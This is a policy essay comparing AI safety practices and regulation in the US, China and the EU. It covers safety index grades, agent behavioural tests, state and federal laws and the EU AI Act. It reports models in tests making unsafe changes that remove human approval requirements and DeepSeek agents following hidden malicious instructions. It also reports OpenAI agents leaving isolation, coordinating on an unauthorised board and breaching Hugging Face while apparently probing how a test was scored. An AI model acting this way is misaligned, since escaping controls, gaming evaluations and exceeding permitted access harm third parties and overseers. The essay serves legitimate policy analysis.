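| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. But the gap between two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is almost twice as large, at 2.01 points.

With only eight American and Chinese companies, the national gap could be partly luck. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight, and three of those picks have an average as low as the Chinese companies' average. So chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time.

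Small differences between companies' scores are less informative, because a company's score can shift between editions. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, 1.02 in the December 2025 edition and 0.47 in a later one. The American average was ahead in all three, by 0.8 to 1.3 points.

The best American companies are also becoming less strict. Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, and so have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

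### Do the grades measure safety or openness?

Chinese developers trail American developers mostly in what they publish. In risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, American grades average 1.8 points and Chinese grades average zero. In current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, real incidents and military use, the American average is 1.5 and the Chinese average is 1.4. Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than Meta and xAI in this category, although companies with more users also have more opportunities to cause incidents.

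The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, since a company could test its models thoroughly and tell nobody. But secret tests can't reassure a rival government or the public, so it is reasonable to give companies little credit for them.

The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got the four lowest scores. This may be partly because answering is itself an indicator and gives the experts more to grade, but companies that do little safety work also have less reason to answer. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a policy position that a careful developer could reasonably disagree with.

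The institute didn't grade ByteDance or Moonshot, which makes the best Chinese model. It graded no British-owned or Australian developers. Its evidence predates the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI's C grade doesn't reflect that attack.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It scored them from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In July 2025, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The comparison included no Chinese or EU frameworks. METR's older *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, and none are from China or the EU.

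A good written safety framework may not lead to good safety practice. xAI scored 75% for naming a person responsible for each major risk, while Google DeepMind scored zero, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). A year later, a reviewer for the institute's AI Safety Index found that xAI had no defined authority for making safety decisions.

### How the models behave

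Behavioural tests don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office assistants that could read and change files. In a typical scenario, a simulated employee first makes harmless requests, then mentions an urgent deadline, and finally asks for something risky, such as removing the rule that a human must approve a new AI system before release. The model fails only if it makes the unsafe change, regardless of what it says.

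An assistant that never did anything would pass every time, so the researchers also calculated a Safe Agency Score:

S = B × max(H − U, 0).

Here *B* is the share of harmless tasks the model completes correctly, *H* is how often it changes files when the request is harmless, and *U* is how often it makes the unsafe change when the request is risky. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex changed files in 91.9% of harmless cases and made the unsafe change in 23.1% of risky ones. The difference is 68.8 points, and the model completed nearly all the harmless tasks correctly, so its score was 68.5%.

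| Model | Developer | Country | Unsafe changes | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | US | 20.5% | 45.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | China | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | US | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | 25.0% | 41.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | China | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 41.7% | 39.5% |
| Devstral 2512 | Mistral | France | 50.6% | 10.7% |
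| Seed 2.0 Lite | ByteDance | China | 87.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | US | 92.9% | 0.0% |

The American models made the unsafe change 45.5% of the time on average and the Chinese models 42.5%. These averages are close partly because each country has one model with a very high failure rate. The median favours the US, at 23% for American models and 38% for Chinese models. Bisconti and colleagues conclude that the developer matters more than the country, which is consistent with failure rates that vary by more than 65 percentage points within each country.

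Mistral's failure rate is 50.6% in the main results and 48.8% in the paper's comparison of countries. Both figures may be too low. The researchers' automated judge gave no clear verdict in 66 of Devstral's 156 risky cases, and rated Devstral as clearly avoiding the unsafe change in only 11. The EU, where Mistral is based, has the most ambitious AI law, but Mistral's model wasn't unusually safe.

The nine models failed an average of 93.3% of the time when a request would weaken human control over AI. Moonshot's Kimi had the lowest failure rate, at 70%, while Claude failed 80% of the time and GPT-5.3 Codex failed every time. The requests looked like ordinary paperwork, so the models may not have detected the danger.

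I wouldn't use these results to rank countries, because the researchers ran each scenario only once per model, and Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite are small, cheap models, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was DeepSeek's best. The results do show that American models can behave unsafely.

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, reported a much larger national difference. In its tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

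But DeepSeek is only one company, and it has the lowest rating of the three Chinese companies in the index. American companies also differ widely. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested models from four American developers and estimated that the cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

### What China requires

Chinese developers must register their algorithms, label AI-generated content and assess the security of a generative AI service before offering it to the public. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service or remove it from app stores. They also use technical standards that are voluntary in name to judge whether companies have met their legal duties.

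These rules deal mainly with public services, data and content. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks. The security assessment applies before a public launch, so a developer could apparently use a dangerous model internally without one. The city of Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI, but Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the possible dangers, but its specific testing requirements cover only cyberattacks.

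China's government does recognise the larger dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 asks developers to test regularly for loss of control and calls for safeguards against the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework isn't law, but it suggests that national standards will follow. China is also drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. According to Bisconti and colleagues, it should cover human intervention in high-risk operations, monitoring and emergency shutdown.

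Chinese developers have done little of this on their own. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks, and none reported testing their models in the index for biological or chemical weapons risks. Z.ai has some procedures for handling incidents and reducing the risks of internal use, and Alibaba is more open than other Chinese companies about its models' misbehaviour. But the reviewers described leaving long-term safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

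A more charitable explanation is that American companies make voluntary promises partly because they have few binding rules, while Chinese companies wait for instructions and often start complying with draft rules. Four American companies have already weakened their promises, so it isn't obvious which system is more reliable.

If China led, safety would therefore depend mostly on the Chinese government. It could order every Chinese developer to run the same safety tests. But if officials underestimated the danger, the companies would have no serious plans of their own to fall back on.

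### Would China give its best model away?

If Chinese developers kept releasing open weights after taking the lead, anyone with enough chips could run the world's most capable model without its safeguards. A terrorist group would no longer have to wait months for open models to catch up with closed ones, and defenders would lose that time to prepare.

Open weights would also reduce the risk of concentrated power, because no single government or company could block everyone else's access to the model. This benefit would be limited if only a few organisations had enough chips to run many copies.

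A Chinese developer that took the lead might well stop releasing its models' weights. Releasing them helps a developer that is behind win users and a good reputation, but a developer that is ahead would be giving its advantage to American rivals with far more compute. Beijing might also forbid the release of a model that could help a foreign army. China's current practice is therefore better evidence of what it does while behind than of what it would do with AGI.

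### Is an authoritarian lead more dangerous?

Even if Chinese developers tested their models perfectly, the Chinese government could use AGI to make its rule permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or take part in a coup. Aschenbrenner warns in *Situational Awareness* that a ruler with superintelligence could replace them with machines that always obey. Better alignment wouldn't prevent this, because the AGI would be doing what the ruler wanted. China also has no competitive elections, independent courts or free press to stop its leaders from doing this.

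Democratic governments can misuse AI too. The Pentagon pressured Anthropic to drop its contract restrictions, and Future of Life Institute notes that the US has used AI to choose targets in its campaign against Iran. When an interviewer asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike on a school that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system.

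Anthropic refused the Pentagon in public and won in court. A Chinese company would have little hope of doing the same with the Chinese army. This freedom to refuse is an advantage of an American lead, but AGI could weaken it, because an American president with obedient AI systems would depend less on people who might refuse an illegal order.

The political system matters much less if the developer loses control. An AGI that escaped from an American company would be no more likely to obey American law than one that escaped from a Chinese company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. No company in the index scored higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

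A country's political system could still affect whether anyone hears about a problem in time. Employees of American companies can go to journalists, Congress or the courts, although the reviewers criticised Meta for suppressing dissent. They found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but the Chinese government censors the press, so this is only weak evidence that there was no retaliation.

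### Country, company or money?

Mistral's score is the best clue to why Chinese developers score badly. Mistral operates in a democracy and under the EU's AI Act, but like the Chinese companies, it has much less money than the American leaders and releases open weights. It scored lower than all three Chinese companies, which suggests that money and release policy explain a good part of the gap between American and Chinese developers. A small company can't afford as many safety researchers, and a developer that releases weights can't enforce its safeguards.

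Money doesn't guarantee good safety practices, though. At the end of 2025, xAI had about half as much compute as Anthropic and far more than Mistral, yet reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Safety practices evidently also depend a great deal on the choices of a company's leaders.

To separate the effect of country from these other causes, we would need to compare rich Chinese developers that keep their models closed with similar American ones. ByteDance is the closest to such a Chinese developer, but it isn't in the index. Its Seed 2.0 Lite did very badly in *Boiling the Frog*, but Google is richer and its model did even worse.

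National averages also give too much weight to companies unlikely to build AGI first. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three favourites on Metaculus, have the three highest scores in the index. Their average score, weighted by their chances of building AGI first, is 2.29, about 1.5 points above the Chinese average. Country is therefore a better guide to the likely leader's safety practices than the national averages suggest, though in existential safety the difference is only between a D or D+ and an F.

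## What does American leadership mean for safety?

California would require an American company that built AGI today to publish its safety plans and report some serious accidents. Almost everything the federal government asked of it would be voluntary. The US also has skilled outside evaluators, and they were busy in 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

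### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for frontier developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as milder than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

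New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois' SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but New York also sets a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains how the three differ on audits and whistleblowers.

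| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from January 1, 2028) |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, stronger than California's |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

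To keep audits honest, Illinois bars auditors and AI developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars developers from making payment depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

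In October 2026, California added two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that deal with AI auditors rather than models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes them as creating a process for validating auditors, and names only Illinois as a state that requires safety audits.

None of this sets a minimum level of safety. Each developer writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for failing to publish or follow that plan. A developer can also weaken its plan, as Anthropic did in February, as long as it publishes the new version.

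The fines are tiny. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For OpenAI or Anthropic, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue. The laws will work mainly by giving employees, journalists and investors a written promise that they can compare with what the company did.

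### Models that never leave the company

The California and Illinois laws clearly cover internal deployment. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model, as well as from releasing it, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Illinois law also covers catastrophic risks from internal use, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

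These duties cover models that foreign market access rules don't. But SB 53 exempts the developers' reports from California's public records law, so outsiders may never see them. And if a summary alarms the Office of Emergency Services, SB 53 gives the office no power to make the company stop.

### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

Congress can override state law by passing a statute, which lawyers call pre-emption. It hadn't done so for AI by December 2026, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

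Trump has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

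Butler's argument about the executive order is well supported, but a threat can work without a court victory. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. The change matters little for AGI because the law dealt mostly with AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring, but it shows how a state might give in to legal pressure.

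The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require risk management and outside evaluation, but would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If AGI arrives in late 2030, as Metaculus forecasts, three years would be most of the time left before it.

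In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. These would be the bill's most useful rules for AGI, because a company automating its own research could advance very quickly without releasing anything.

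### Federal testing without a federal law

The Trump administration's main policy document on AI, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), supports testing frontier models and research on controlling them, but its title reflects its priorities fairly well. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises its security policy as vigilance against foreign adversaries, using export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening. Those measures help to keep American technology away from China, but they don't address the risk of an American company losing control of its own model.

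CAISI, the Commerce Department body that estimated China's lag at eight months, is responsible for most federal testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards so that its testers can see the models' full capabilities. Some testing can take place in classified settings.

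This is better access than most governments have. But CAISI depends on the developers' goodwill, and it can't forbid a release even if it finds a serious danger. It is also the industry's main point of contact in government, which is awkward because it may have to report unfavorable findings to the same companies.

In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft had 90 days, so officials who wanted less regulation evidently got some of what they wanted. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving people or designing biological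 viruses could therefore fall outside the scheme.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the framework's details in August but hadn't published them by September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Because the test was classified and the framework unpublished, the public had to rely mostly on such faith.

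### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board read the reports. The companies also promised to make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

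Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties and gives the government no new power to block a model (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). It also names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). President Biden got similar voluntary promises in 2023 from companies whose models were far weaker.

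Still, the accord has had some effect. Officials met the signatories on December 3, and the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. If they keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois can demand them. But these auditors will report to each company's own board, while Illinois will make companies publish at least part of the audit results.

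The accord could also cause legal trouble, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed competition lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (October 4, 2026). The group has 120 days, until early February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, it asked the president's scientific advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

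Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue with the companies and cites the way financial regulators manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Bank supervision is a good model in some ways, because supervisors see confidential information and talk to managers constantly. But they also have legal powers to use when talking fails, whereas Clayton's group can only make recommendations. The group's tasks include studying the harm from too much regulation.

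### When the agents got out

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI was supposed to be supervising the agents, but it didn't discover that they were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI then gave outsiders enough access to investigate. METR reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which breached a real company. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

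Anthropic had its own failures. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, so the public may have learned about the earliest breach three months late. Either Anthropic didn't know for most of that time, which would mean its monitoring was poor, or it knew and was slow to disclose the breach. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

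Voluntary oversight worked worst at the beginning, when companies needed to notice what their agents were doing, and better afterwards. The companies disclosed embarrassing facts, and OpenAI paused some training and let METR and Redwood Research publish detailed findings. Chinese developers haven't published anything comparable. But OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, and the public knows only about the incidents that somebody detected.

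The testing schemes were badly suited to this kind of accident. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model, so a 30-day review before release would have come too late. CAISI can test unreleased models, but only when a developer offers them.

It is also unclear whether California's law required a report. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. But the law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, so the attack might count on that basis. If it did, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, 15 days after it realised what had happened. A 72-hour deadline like the one in Illinois would have expired on July 23, but it would not have made OpenAI notice the attack any sooner.

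Federal authorities responded mostly with investigations. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September. On September 30 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack. The FTC can act against a company that misled customers about its safety practices, but it has no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough to train. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to talk with the companies the FTC is investigating.

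According to its reported charter, the force will consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. This question was still open after the summer of 2026, which shows how little federal law there was. In Congress, a new cross-party group of House members plans to investigate future incidents quickly through its members' contacts in the companies, the government and the intelligence agencies. Informal inquiries are better than nothing, but a company that wants to hide an incident can decline to answer them.

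### The powers Washington already has

Federal officials can put heavy pressure on a developer without a new law, as the Pentagon and the Commerce Department showed with Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon's supply chain risk label can do more damage than a fine because it can deter other customers who work for the military.

These powers are strong, but each president decides how to use them. Biden used the Defense Production Act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office. The Pentagon later threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use. A future president who feared losing control of AI could use the law for safety again without waiting for Congress, although companies would probably challenge the order in court.

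The threat of retaliation could also make companies less honest. If the government punishes a developer for refusing a military request, others may hesitate to report problems that would give officials a reason to intervene. A law with clear duties and a right of appeal would be less likely to discourage such reports.

### A government-led project

The government could also take charge of building AGI. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a 2025 workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated how likely this was. Their average estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

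That figure is the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the US builds the first such system by 2035. A project counts as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop training and gets the finished model. A company's project wouldn't count if the president could halt training but didn't acquire the model, or if a law only made the company hand over a copy afterwards.

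The estimate breaks down as follows:

| How the government leads | Chance |
|---|---|
| A consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalising a company partway through | 4% |
| Legally compelling a company | 3% |

Participants thought the government would prefer to cooperate with companies because it needs their staff. They also saw historical evidence both for and against a government-led project. In the workshop's data, the government led 78% of past American megaprojects but only 23% of AI developments. One argument against a government project was that AI might advance too quickly, and with too few attention-grabbing signs, for officials to react in time.

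The professional forecasters gave an average of 28% and the policy experts 40%. The forecasters' lower figure may deserve more weight because they had good records of predicting events, but the experts knew more about how the US government works. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The Metaculus forecast for a related question about "transformative AI" was only 13% at the time. With 11 participants and such a wide interval, the 34% estimate shows little more than that a government project is quite possible.

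A consortium could end the race between the leading American companies. But the participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if a government-led project succeeded. Multiplying that by the chance that such a project succeeds first gives about a 16% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the first such system. The project would be very secretive, and outside evaluators like METR might lose access. The California and Illinois laws would offer little protection, because states generally can't regulate the federal government.

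### Experts, lobbyists and voters

The best reason to prefer an American lead is that many people in the US can find problems and talk about them publicly. The three developers with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index are American-owned, and METR and Redwood Research are both American. Several 2026 accidents became public within weeks, and the Chinese government seems very unlikely to let a private group publish a detailed account of one.

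But American companies have money to spend on politics as well as on safety. TechNet, a technology lobby group, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Another lobby group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The CCIA also claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster use of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on its assumptions about the effects of regulation.

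The industry is divided on regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, and Amodei wants every frontier company regulated. Companies asking for national rules may partly hope to replace stricter state ones, which is why Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act matters so much.

Voters have given Congress a reason to act on AI. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Some groups want the new Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically dangerous models, a power that no American agency now has.

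However, Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override him. They would need four Republicans just to reach the 60 votes usually required to get a bill through the Senate. Democrats could try to attach safety rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, as members of both parties are trying to do with chip controls. The accord itself says it may make sense to turn the companies' promises into law "over time".

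States can probably act sooner than the federal government. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states in November, and Fiefia plans to bring back a Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. Since most frontier developers sell nationwide, one strict state can change what they do everywhere. But a state has much less access than the federal government to classified intelligence about foreign rivals, and it can't negotiate with China. If a safe AGI required American companies to slow down together, differing state reporting laws would be a poor way to organise the slowdown.

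## How would leadership by the European Union affect safety?

The EU has stricter rules for advanced AI than the US, but a European lead would improve safety less than that difference suggests. American developers already have to follow the EU's AI Act when they sell in the EU, and the Act mostly exempts models kept for internal use, wherever the developer is based. The main gain would be the EU's power over the leading company, which couldn't escape the rules by staying out of the European market.

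### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Training the largest models of 2025 took about 50 times the EU threshold. Training compute is a crude guide to danger, since a small model distilled from a large one can be very capable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

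Developers have to notify the Commission when they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 55 of the Act then gives them four main duties:

- **Evaluation:** test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation:** assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, releasing or using it.
- **Incident reporting:** tell the authorities about serious incidents without undue delay.
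- **Cybersecurity:** protect the model and the machines it runs on.

These duties also cover open-weight models. The Act excuses the developers of some less capable open models from part of the paperwork, but that exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. These systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

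### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 is short and leaves a lot unspecified, so independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how to comply. Its chapter on the most capable models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments, which roughly follow a model from planning to use.

A developer starts by writing a frontier safety framework, which must set measurable levels of risk, describe the safeguards for each level and estimate when the developer's models will reach the next level. The developer gives a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

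For each model, the developer identifies the risks, which must include biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It works out how each harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators should take part unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe.

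The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If they aren't, it has promised to stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them. This promise to pause is weaker than it sounds because the developer chooses the definition of "acceptable". Anthropic signed the Code and later weakened its own promise to pause, which it could do without breaking the Code if it defined acceptable risk loosely enough.

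The Code also requires the developer to add safeguards to the model and protect its weights from theft, including by its own employees. By the time it releases the model, the developer must give the AI Office a report explaining its tests and why it considers the risks acceptable. It doesn't need the office's approval before release. It must make someone responsible for each risk and give them enough money and staff to manage it, and it must not punish whistleblowers.

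After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. If the five-day limit applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had until July 25, ten days earlier than California's deadline would have been. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them publicly.

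Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

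The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to fix problems and restrict a model's sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, roughly the average for OpenAI and Anthropic, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest fine under the Illinois law. That is still only 11 days' revenue, so a developer in a close race might risk it. Losing access to the European market would probably worry the developer more.

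The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In others, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In *KI-Angriffe*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

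In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. It later asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

On December 4, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still deciding whether to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that day that the Commission planned to open them in December or January, but a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

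A shortage of experts is one reason for the slow pace. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Farrell (2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*) criticised the office for hiring technical specialists on contracts renewed yearly for at most six years. The office began looking for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, by the end of July 2026.

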